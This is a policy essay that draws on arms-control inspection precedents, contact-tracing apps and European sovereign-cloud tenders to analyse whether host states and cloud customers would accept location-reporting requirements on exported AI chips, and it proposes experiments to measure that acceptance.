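Since the 1980s, arms-control negotiators have asked for access to factories, laboratories and missile bases that their owners wanted to keep closed. The usual compromise is managed access, in which the host may hide sensitive items but must still show that it is complying. Some states that refused open inspection accepted managed access, while others rejected even that. A few of the commitments to allow access have never been tested.

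### The right to cover things up

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, including one that the state never declared. The treaty text, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets a timetable:

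1. The state making the request names the site and explains its suspicion. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country.
2. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site.
3. Within 36 hours, the host brings the inspectors to the edge of the site.
4. If the two sides disagree about where the boundary runs, they can negotiate for another 72 hours.
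5. The inspectors get inside no later than 108 hours, or four and a half days, after they arrived.

The host may then remove papers, drape covers over equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present. It can also offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose which buildings or rooms to see, up to a set number or percentage. In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to prove that whatever it has hidden is innocent. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors may not keep irrelevant material. The team cannot include citizens of the accusing or accused state.

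The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programmes, has a similar rule in its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives its inspectors wider access than the standard one. Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access to protect "proprietary or commercially sensitive information", among other things (reprinted in Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The restrictions must not stop the agency from obtaining "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

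The protocol also protects the host state from surprise and hasty judgement. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They give their reasons in writing, and they may not draw conclusions from an inconsistency until the state has had a chance to explain it. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act gives no such guarantee to an operator whose chip fails a location check.

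The Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Malaysia signed in 2005 but has not brought it into force, and Saudi Arabia and Brazil are not on the list of signatories. So not all the countries that now host American chips accepted managed access when an international body offered it.

### Brazil's hidden centrifuges

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a uranium-enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges that its navy had designed. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs need. IAEA inspectors visited in February and March. According to Agência Brasil, the government said it had closed only the centrifuge area to them. Brazil claimed its centrifuges were up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design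 by looking at them.

Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* identifies the centrifuge bearings as the secret Brazil was protecting. Brazil said its centrifuges used two magnetic bearings instead of one, and it reportedly feared that two hours would not be enough time to cover them before a visit. The IAEA wanted a fuller view to make sure nobody was diverting uranium to a weapons programme.

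Brazil offered to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant. Simple accounting shows how much this could reveal. Suppose that 1,000 kg of natural uranium goes in, of which 0.711% is uranium-235. The operator reports 111.1 kg of reactor fuel at 4% and 888.9 kg of waste at 0.3%. The uranium-235 on each side should match:

in: 1,000 × 0.711% = 7.11 kg

out: (111.1 × 4%) + (888.9 × 0.3%) = 4.44 + 2.67 = 7.11 kg

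If the operator had diverted some of the uranium-235, the second figure would be lower, so inspectors could detect the diversion without seeing the centrifuges' bearings. But this calculation cannot reveal uranium that the operator secretly feeds in and takes out through another pipe, so inspectors also need to check the pipework.

The settlement followed this logic fairly closely. Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that inspectors saw the pipes and valves in October 2004 but not the other centrifuge parts. In November the IAEA accepted Brazil's proposal, which the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said would allow credible inspections. Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the plant's first section but apparently had to redesign the casings for later sections. The IAEA added surveillance at the points where gas enters and leaves.

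Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* disputes the commercial explanation. It argues that Brazil was more likely hiding where the centrifuges came from, and says there is evidence that German experts had helped. The compromise could not settle that question, but the IAEA did not need it to, because inspectors can check that no uranium is missing without knowing who designed the centrifuges.

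The Resende case is good evidence that a state may accept a check at the edges of a process after refusing one inside it. There is little evidence that this leads to wider acceptance, since Brazil still had not signed the Additional Protocol 21 years later. Squassoni and Fite explain that Brazilian officials also objected to their country being singled out when others had admitted to secret nuclear work and Brazil had not broken its commitments under the nuclear treaty.

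### A green light for a warhead

A nuclear warhead is harder to inspect than a centrifuge, because even measuring its radiation can reveal how it works. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe an attempt to solve this problem with an information barrier, a device that takes a sensitive measurement and shows only whether the object passed.

Britain and Norway held a mock inspection in Norway in June 2009. They swapped roles, so Norway played a nuclear power called Torland and British staff played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Torland was dismantling a bomb, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium. The teams used an information barrier, a device that measured gamma rays from a sealed container and compared them with the declared material. It showed a green light if the material was there and a red light if it was missing or there was too little, then deleted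 the data. They used it four times during the dismantlement and got a green light each time.

Torland controlled what the inspectors could carry away by having them hand over phones and watches, walking them through a metal detector and giving them numbered notepads, which its staff read afterwards. For their part, the inspectors mixed glitter into the adhesive on the container seals and photographed the random pattern, so that Torland could not swap a seal without their noticing.

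By the end, both teams had high confidence that they had met their obligations, though the exercise exposed several weaknesses. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Torland also learned to watch for harmless answers that might become sensitive when combined. Similarly, a daily "yes" from numbered chips would reveal a cluster's size over time.

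The most fundamental difficulty was that the green light proved only that a container held the declared material, not that the object was a bomb. Chips pose a similar problem, because a timed reply shows that a genuine chip is near Singapore but not who controls it.

Both sides also had to trust the barrier. Torland, the host, supplied all the equipment used in the secret area, so the inspectors worried that it might have rigged the equipment. The two countries had designed the barrier together from ordinary commercial parts, and inspectors could ask the host to swap a module and then take the original away to examine. With AI chips, the host would be the suspicious side, because a company in the inspecting country makes the device that operates inside the host's building. Joint design would help there too, but NVIDIA is very unlikely to let Malaysian engineers redesign a GPU. A small separate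 processor, of the kind researchers have proposed for sealed enclosures, is a more plausible candidate for joint design.

American inspectors used a simple form of the same idea under a 1987 treaty, which required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the similar-looking SS-25. They measured neutrons coming from the closed canisters, because the SS-20's three warheads gave a different pattern from the SS-25's one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls this a creative solution to a hard problem, but warns that AI has no equivalent measurement for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. The warning is fair for judging models but applies less to location checks, which also rest on a physical measurement.

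More detailed measurements are harder to make acceptable. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that detailed radiation spectra contain so much data that it is difficult to prove they reveal no secrets. An operator would have the same trouble proving that a year of minute-by-minute power readings revealed nothing about a customer's model.

Even a well-designed procedure can fail to reassure people. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the United States and Britain rehearsed an inspection between two fictional nuclear powers, Tachonia and Avalonia, in 2010 and 2011. The participants were close allies and had negotiated the equipment and protocol beforehand. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the exercise still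 showed that confidence in the process "could be easily disrupted".

### Missile data between rivals

The closest arms-control parallel to chip telemetry is the data a missile transmits during a test flight, such as its acceleration and fuel use. Experts can use this data to work out how heavy a load the missile can carry.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the START treaty of 1991 to share data from their missile flight tests. With limited exceptions, each side had to broadcast the data without encryption. It also had to give the other side recordings from the flight and the information needed to interpret them. The data helped each side check the other's compliance with the treaty's limit on the total load its missiles could carry.

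Its successor, New START, had no such limit, and the two sides shared much less data. From 2011, each side shared data on the same number of its own launches, up to five a year, and chose which ones. They based the amount of disclosure on what the treaty needed, plus a little more for reassurance. This is the best precedent for limiting chip reports to what an export licence requires.

The exchange is also evidence that governments can accept sharing very revealing telemetry. The two countries were bitter rivals, and the data concerned weapons aimed at each other. But each side got the same kind of data in return, and neither could make the other test with rigged instruments. A cloud operator in Johor that sends its utilisation figures to California gets no American figures back.

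Reciprocity did not preserve the arrangement once relations collapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes that the expiry left no nuclear arms control agreement in force.

### Chemical plants and vaccine plants

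Chemical companies had much to lose from the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, because inspectors would visit civilian plants as well as weapons factories. Before the negotiations ended, more than a dozen governments held trial inspections at working sites. The United States held one in 1989 at a commercial plant in West Virginia. Britain rehearsed challenge inspections at its military sites and concluded that a host could usually protect its secrets while answering the inspectors' questions.

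These trials turned a general fear of spying into a list of specific problems, such as which records an inspector should see and whether samples could leave the site. The main American industry association helped shape the confidentiality rules and came to support the treaty. The trials were probably not the only reason for its support, because the convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, which gave companies a commercial interest in their governments joining.

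The 1972 convention banning biological weapons, by contrast, did not provide for inspections. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add them. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), American drug companies lobbied against the protocol in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. In July 2001 the US government rejected the draft, saying the measures would put defence and business secrets at risk and would not catch cheats. The other countries did not go ahead without the US, and the convention still has no inspectors.

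The draft had let hosts limit what visitors could see, so managed access alone was not enough to win acceptance. What inspectors look for explains part of the difference. A chemical inspector can test a sample for a listed substance and ignore everything else in it. A vaccine plant may use the same tanks and even the same microbes as a weapons plant, so an inspector would have to ask what the work was for. The microbe in a sample could also itself be the company's trade secret.

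AI chips present both kinds of problem. Whether a chip is in a barred country is a narrow question with a recognisable answer, like whether a nerve agent is present. Whether a Chinese company is using a chip in Malaysia to train a forbidden model is more like the problem at the vaccine plant. If this comparison holds, limited access should make location checks much easier to accept than checks on how customers use their chips.

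The rejection is also awkward for the United States because its reasons for refusing inspectors in 2001 were much the same as those host states and cloud companies now give for refusing American checks.

### An inspection that nobody has requested

The challenge inspection is the strongest form of managed access in any of these treaties. No member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). OPCW staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) notes.

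A request for an inspection amounts to a public accusation. The accuser may have to expose its intelligence sources, and it will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. Members have instead asked for less formal missions to countries including Syria, Britain and Malaysia.

The 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to open any site within days, but none has had to do so, which makes it hard to say what they have accepted in practice. By May 2025, 51 of them had not named the airports or border crossings where inspectors would enter. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, but inspectors verified this through scheduled work at declared sites.

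*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* uses the chemical inspections as a model and proposes challenge inspections for facilities suspected of exceeding a limit on computing power. A state that suspected a rival's data centre would have the same reasons not to request one as states have with chemical inspections. Routine checks avoid this problem because a server queries every chip each month, so no one has to make an accusation.

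Routine checks can also miss undeclared activity. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites every year, but the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* says that these visits left a large secret weapons programme virtually undetected. Iraq could easily accept the inspections because they did not cover the places where it did its weapons work. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that chip inspections should be part of a wider system that looks for evasion as well as confirming what an operator has declared. For example, a scheme that checked only the chips still in their original building would miss any that had been smuggled out.

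### Taking the methods into a data centre

Some of the techniques would transfer to data centres quite well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests limiting inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks, where they would look for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Suppose the laboratory's 8,192 chips sit in 1,024 machines and a smuggler has emptied 5% of them. If inspectors open 60 machines at random, the chance that they miss every empty one is about:

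0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

The inspectors would catch the smuggler about 95% of the time while leaving 94% of the machines closed. If the smuggler had emptied only 1% of the machines, the inspectors would more often than not find nothing. An inspector can count the chips in a machine while its screens are off and its data is encrypted, so the customer need not reveal its work.

Checking how chips are used is much harder. The chemical convention lets a host cover or switch off computer systems, but in a data centre those are what the inspector came to check. Four and a half days is also plenty of time to delete a training run. Moving thousands of chips in that time would be far harder to hide, especially with someone recording every vehicle at the gate.

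*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method closer to the Resende solution. It would fingerprint all data entering and leaving a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust. The fingerprints would give inspectors raw evidence to compare with the operator's declared work. Like a uranium balance, the method would not find undeclared equipment.

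A building's design and location can also make inspection easier to accept. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a data centre's design, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, to make sure it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring exposes less. This doesn't help a ministry whose 500 chips already share a building with commercial ones.

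*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the fullest comparison with nuclear inspections. Baker is fairly optimistic that secrecy concerns would be manageable if engineers first developed private and secure ways to inspect chips. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But Baker also expects states to accept a smaller burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because most governments treat AI security as a lower priority. That was a reasonable judgement in 2023, though governments have since become much more worried about AI.

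### What states received in return for access

States rarely accepted managed access for its own sake. It came with other terms, and most of these are missing from chip reporting.

| Condition | Where it accompanied acceptance | Chip reporting so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Missile data; chemical inspections | American data centres do not report to host states |
| An international inspectorate | IAEA and chemical inspections | NVIDIA receives the reports, and BIS may see them |
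| Equipment that the host approves | UK–Norway exercise | NVIDIA makes the chip and runs the service; operators can read the reporting program's code |
| Negotiated limits | Resende; the Additional Protocol | NVIDIA sets the terms for neoclouds; Gulf companies negotiated their own |
| Benefits tied to membership | Nuclear technology; chemical trade | Access to chips, without a lasting guarantee |

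Reciprocity seems to matter most between rivals. Washington and Moscow are unlikely to have shared missile data without getting something in return, and China would probably expect the same for access to its data centres. Weaker states, however, have accepted one-sided rules. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections to prove it, while five nuclear powers keep their arsenals and face far lighter obligations. This imbalance still causes resentment. Even in the friendly Norwegian exercise, Torland's team felt that inviting inspectors without gaining the right to inspect in return had weakened its bargaining position.

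An international inspectorate may suit countries like Malaysia better. The inspected state is normally a member of the IAEA, whose governing board approves the confidentiality rules that its staff follow. The state can reject individual inspectors and receives the results of each visit. NVIDIA offers nothing comparable, and the consultants who oversee some Gulf projects need US government approval.

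The IAEA's experience also offers a precedent for continuous reporting. Article 14 of the Additional Protocol requires states to permit "attended and unattended transmission" of data from the agency's surveillance and measuring devices, including by satellite. Well over a hundred states have therefore agreed to let a foreign-based body receive automatic reports from equipment at their nuclear sites. The transmission must take account of commercially sensitive information, and either the state or the agency can ask to put the details in a written arrangement. A government that accepts this for a reactor but objects to a monthly signal from a chip probably objects more to who receives the signal than to the signal itself.

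Host approval of equipment is the inspection condition that chip reporting comes closest to meeting in software, but the one it is furthest from meeting in hardware. An operator can read the reporting program's code but cannot swap out part of a chip and test it, whereas the design of the UK–Norway information barrier allowed parts to be swapped out and tested.

The benefits are the strongest part of the American offer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) applies the nuclear treaty's bargain to AI, offering access in return for compliance, with private checks carried out locally to ease worries about sovereignty. Advanced chips are at least as attractive to most governments as civilian nuclear technology was. But an operator that passes every chip check has no right to the next shipment, while the nuclear treaty recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy.

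The order in which states accepted these measures may also matter. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before the long-range missiles that mattered more to them. Baker therefore recommends that the system for AI start with limited powers that can grow quickly if governments want. This is sensible advice for an exporter state, but a host could read it as a plan for the expansion it fears. The IAEA's standard agreement addresses that fear by requiring both parties to consent to any amendment. Brazil used the same freedom to refuse new terms when it accepted inspectors at Resende but declined the Additional Protocol. Operators have no similar right to refuse changes to NVIDIA's terms.

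## Whether revealing less would change decisions

Brazil let inspectors into Resende once they agreed not to look at the centrifuge bearings, so revealing less can sometimes turn a refusal into an acceptance. Whether it would do the same for AI chips depends on how much of a buyer's reluctance comes from what the chips reveal. No government has publicly had to choose between two reporting designs, so the closest evidence comes from phone apps and cloud services, where governments and users were offered a more private option.

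### A threshold for acceptance

A simple model helps to separate the reasons for refusing. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding from the literature. A host state accepts reporting chips if:

V > D + pL

Here V is how much more the chips are worth to the host than its best alternative, such as Huawei's chips. D is the harm from everything the reports disclose, p is the chance that somebody later cuts the host off, and L is the damage a cut-off would do.

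Suppose D is 15, p is 20% and L is 300. Then pL is 60, and the host accepts if V is above 75. A design that halves D lowers the threshold to 67.5. A host that values the chips at 70 would now accept, but one that values them at 50 would still refuse, and one at 100 would have accepted anyway. If 100 hosts had values spread evenly between 0 and 150, five would switch to accepting, and only ten would switch even if the chip disclosed nothing.

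The result is very sensitive to p, and a change in reporting can move p in either direction.

| Design | D | p | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed reports | 15 | 20% | 75 |
| Private reports, same chance of a cut-off | 7.5 | 20% | 67.5 |
| Private reports that make a cut-off harder to target | 7.5 | 15% | 52.5 |
| Private reports that leave Washington more suspicious | 7.5 | 25% | 82.5 |

In the last row, the private design loses hosts that the detailed one would have kept. A 2.5 percentage point increase in p would cancel the benefit of halving D. p could plausibly move in either direction, since detailed records can give an exporter grounds for a cut-off but can also clear an honest operator.

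The model leaves out the objection about consent, which would remain even if D were zero. It also treats the decision as yes or no, but Malaysia and Singapore have mostly bargained.

### Why a customer's sum looks different

For example, a laboratory might save 12 by renting from a Malaysian neocloud instead of an American one, but put the harm from exposing its work (D) at 15. Its expected loss from a cut-off (pL) might be only 3, because it could switch providers. Its threshold for moving would then be 18, so it would stay with the American company. Halving D would lower the threshold to 10.5, and the laboratory would move to the Malaysian neocloud.

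Disclosure makes up five-sixths of this customer's threshold but only a fifth of the state's. The numbers are invented, but the difference is probably real, because a customer can switch providers much more easily than a country can replace its chips. Some customers will be more like states. A bank that has built its systems around one provider, for example, has good reason to worry about losing access. *Europe wants more than promises from American tech* (Edelman and Lascano Tribin, 2026) describes European businesses questioning how much control they have over technology they depend on.

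### The Apple–Google system

In April 2020 Apple and Google announced a way for phones to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones close to each other exchange random codes over Bluetooth and store them. A person who tests positive can upload the keys that generated their phone's codes. Other phones download these keys and check for matches themselves, so the server never receives a record of who met whom.

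Germany, France and England wanted a centralised version, in which a health authority's server does the matching and officials can study how the virus spreads. But Apple stopped ordinary apps from using Bluetooth properly in the background, so Singapore's early app worked on an iPhone only while the phone was unlocked and the app open. Apple and Google would lift the restriction only for apps that matched contacts on the phone, collected no location data and had a public health authority's backing. They generally allowed one app per country.

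These governments resemble BIS more than Malaysia in that they wanted to receive data. But they also had to accept rules that two American companies had written into products their citizens already used, which is much closer to a host state's position.

Germany gave way within weeks and accepted a decentralised app. *Governing digital crisis responses* quotes a health ministry official as saying, "We really didn't have any other alternative". Privacy still played some part, as some 300 scientists had criticised centralised apps in an open letter and German digital-rights groups had written to the health minister. The official also said the ministry had worried that it would be unable to tell whether a decentralised app worked, but that surveys and voluntary data donations had solved this problem. Washington could similarly ask operators to volunteer extra data when it needs to evaluate a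 region-only check.

England tried its own contact-tracing app, found that it did not work well enough on iPhones, and later switched to Apple and Google's private design. In 2021 the two companies blocked an update that would have let users upload a history of places they had visited. Adopting the private design had therefore given two foreign companies a lasting veto over what the health service could add to its app.

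France refused, and its junior minister for digital affairs said that sovereign states must decide for themselves how to respond to the pandemic. *Sovereignty in the Digital and Contact Tracing Apps* (Tretter, 2022) reviews academic accounts of the dispute, several of which treat the refusal as a claim to control the rules and the data. Critics quoted in the review complain that governments lamented their loss of sovereignty without using the legal powers they had over the two companies. Because of this choice, France's app worked poorly in the background and could not exchange warnings with other European apps.

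*Digital exposure notification tools* (Nebeker, Kareem and colleagues, 2023) counted 128 exposure-notification apps worldwide in mid-2021, of which 75 used the Apple–Google system and 53 did not. These figures do not give a rate of national acceptance, because they count apps rather than governments and 27 of the apps were American. The German and French decisions are more informative. Germany switched to the private design mainly because it was the only one that worked properly on iPhones, which in the model is a gain in V. France objected to who set the terms, which better privacy could not change.

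### What the apps' users wanted

The people who installed these apps are a better guide to cloud customers, because the data was about them. *Positioning Digital Tracing Applications in the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports uptake of 45% in Finland, 24% in Ireland, 21% in Switzerland, 19% in Germany and 13% in Italy. All five countries used the Apple–Google system, so the system's privacy can't explain why uptake in Finland was more than three times that in Italy.

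France's centralised app, StopCovid, reached only about 2% of the population. The government replaced it in October 2020 with a more interactive version, and by March 2021 uptake had risen to 20%, slightly above Germany's figure. The new app still used a central server, so uptake rose without a more private design, though France's second lockdown in autumn 2020 may have contributed.

Who receives the data may matter more than how much they receive. Horvath, Banducci and James (2020), in *Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, asked 1,504 people in the UK to choose between pairs of imaginary apps. People picked a centralised app 55.9% of the time when the National Health Service ran it and 45.9% when the government did, and they picked a decentralised app 47.6% of the time. Changing the recipient from the government to the health service raised an app's share by ten percentage points,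 while decentralising the government's app raised it by less than two. The pairs were not perfectly balanced, because a decentralised app was always paired with a centralised one. Reading about data breaches beforehand made no significant difference.

The British public trusts its health service far more than a Malaysian operator's customers trust NVIDIA or BIS, so those customers may care more about a report's contents. But the experiment suggests that people can accept a revealing report if they trust its recipient.

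*Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* cites an international study in which 37% of participants would not download a contact tracing app even if it protected their data perfectly. The share of cloud customers who would refuse attestation however little it revealed is probably smaller, because a company renting GPUs has more to gain than someone installing a free app.

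### Sovereign clouds

American cloud companies have made European customers a more direct offer, the "sovereign" cloud, in which the customer or a local company may hold the encryption keys, or a European firm may run the data centre on American technology. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell services under this label. Journal du Net's *Comparatif : que valent les clouds dits souverains des hyperscalers ?* (2026) warns that the companies use the same terms for very different approaches.

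The EU's own purchasing is the best test so far. In October 2025 the European Commission announced a €180 million tender for cloud services over six years, which scored bidders on eight aspects of sovereignty (*The Commission moves forward on cloud sovereignty*, 2025). The scale runs from SEAL-0, with no protection, to SEAL-4, with a fully European supply chain from hardware to software (webhosting.today, *The EU just defined what sovereign cloud means*, 2026). Bidders needed at least SEAL-2.

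Four European groups won an EU sovereign cloud contract in April 2026. One of them, led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, includes S3NS, a joint venture between the French firm Thales and Google Cloud. The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) takes this as a sign that foreign technology can qualify if the governance around it is strict enough. That seems right, and it is encouraging for designers of chip reports because the EU had strong political reasons to exclude Google altogether.

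However, the Proximus group reached only SEAL-2, while the other three reached SEAL-3. The Commission describes SEAL-3 as resilient enough to withstand supply disruption from outside the EU. European operation was therefore enough for Google's technology to meet the minimum, but not to match its rivals' resilience to a cut-off. None of the winners reached SEAL-4, which would require European hardware.

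Other European lawmakers may be harder to persuade. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels of sovereignty for public-sector cloud services. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) argues that American companies cannot meet the Act's standards because the US CLOUD Act can compel them to hand over data. Locally held keys can limit what data an American company can hand over, but the company would still be subject to US orders.

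Fear of losing access has also driven demand. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that governments and regulated industries are starting to award contracts on this basis. It says the causes include US restrictions on some technologies and recent cloud failures. Adshead's *Data dive* (2026) likewise links a wave of European and British measures to the US government's demonstration that it could switch off an AI model.

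Most customers have stayed with American providers. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026), European companies and public bodies are turning more to local providers, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google still largely dominate the market. This shows that customers value American services highly, but not that the sovereign versions of those services kept them, since many would presumably have stayed anyway.

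### Is adoption the main limit?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle to hardware governance than technical feasibility. By adoption it means getting chip makers such as NVIDIA, Intel and AMD to take part before the law requires it. NVIDIA's new requirement for foreign neoclouds has made this partly out of date. The paper probably understates the engineering still needed for more private hardware, such as a sealed processor beside the chip.

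The argument is stronger for host states. The paper proposes regional bodies, under organisations such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), that would check the attestations and settle disputes. Malaysia's government might accept sending reports to an ASEAN office but resent sending the same reports to the United States. The United States would have to trust that office not to overlook smuggling.

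But the paper also proposes that chips lose some capability if they miss a regular check-in. In the model, this could raise p and so cancel the gain from a friendlier recipient. The paper cites researcher Lennart Heim's warning that a remote off-switch could significantly deter even allies from using the chips.

A rival view holds that design is secondary because access to chips will persuade buyers anyway. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, proposed using a 2025 American rule that let a company in many countries import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. In places he considered likely smuggling routes, including Malaysia and Singapore, the limit would fall to 200 unless the chips had approved security features. At the $25,000 a chip that his figures imply, the features would be worth:

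1,500 × $25,000 = $37.5 million of extra chips a year

Few companies that needed those chips would turn them down over a monthly location check. The Gulf agreements support this view, because G42 and Humain accepted a duty to report before the requirements were public. If the reporting design was still unsettled then, it can hardly have determined their decision to accept.

Design still matters when access is conditional. Burga's plan would approve both chips that prove their location and chips that an outside party can slow down by revoking a licence. A host might welcome extra chips with a location check but refuse them if they could be slowed down. The precedent he cites also rewarded a protective design. In 2016 BIS exempted data from certain export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard, and the major American cloud companies now advertise that they meet that standard.

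The reward also has to last. In May 2025, the US government withdrew the rule that Burga wanted to amend. A host that had accepted new hardware to qualify for the higher limit would still have had the hardware after the reward was gone. CSIS prefers voluntary verification, with easier access for companies that take part. That would answer the objection about consent better than a mandate, but it depends just as heavily on the US government keeping its promise.

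### Experiments that could settle it

A neocloud could measure what disclosure costs its customers. It would offer the same chips with two reporting designs, one sending full telemetry to NVIDIA and the other only a yes or no on region. Each customer would get a randomly chosen discount for accepting the telemetry. Suppose half the customers accepted it at a discount of 4%. For a laboratory renting 8,192 chips for 30 days at $2 an hour, privacy would then be worth about:

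8,192 × 720 hours × $2 × 4% ≈ $470,000

A simpler version would offer each customer only one design, chosen at random, at the same price. Reliably detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60% would require about 385 customers in each group, so several operators would probably have to pool their results. A public body could run a similar comparison by asking every bidder in a tender to price both designs. The Commission's scoring system shows that a real tender can include such criteria.

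There are too few host states for a randomised trial, and none would let a researcher assign its chip supply at random. A survey experiment with officials and operators is more practical. Each person would see pairs of hypothetical offers whose terms vary at random, and choose one offer from each pair.

| Feature of the offer | Versions |
|---|---|
| What the chips report | Region only; chip identifiers; full telemetry |
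| Who receives it | NVIDIA; BIS; the host's own agency; an international body |
| Cut-off | The chip only reports; the chip needs a renewed licence |
| Future supply | No promise; a five-year guarantee |
| Number of chips | The number requested; half as many again |

These make 96 possible offers, but each person needs to see only some of them. If 150 people each compared five pairs, as in the British study, researchers would have 750 choices from which to estimate how much each feature matters. *Americans’ perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic* used the same method with six features of a contact-tracing app, including who developed it and where it stored data. If a region-only report raised acceptance by 3 points and removing a licence raised it by 15, engineers would know which to work on first.

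Officials' survey answers may not match what they would do, particularly if they expect Washington to read the results. The survey would need to be anonymous, and researchers should compare operators' answers with their behaviour. NVIDIA may already have some evidence of that behaviour, and could publish what share of enrolled operators limited their telemetry while Fleet Intelligence was optional. That share would probably understate the concern, because the operators who minded most may never have enrolled.
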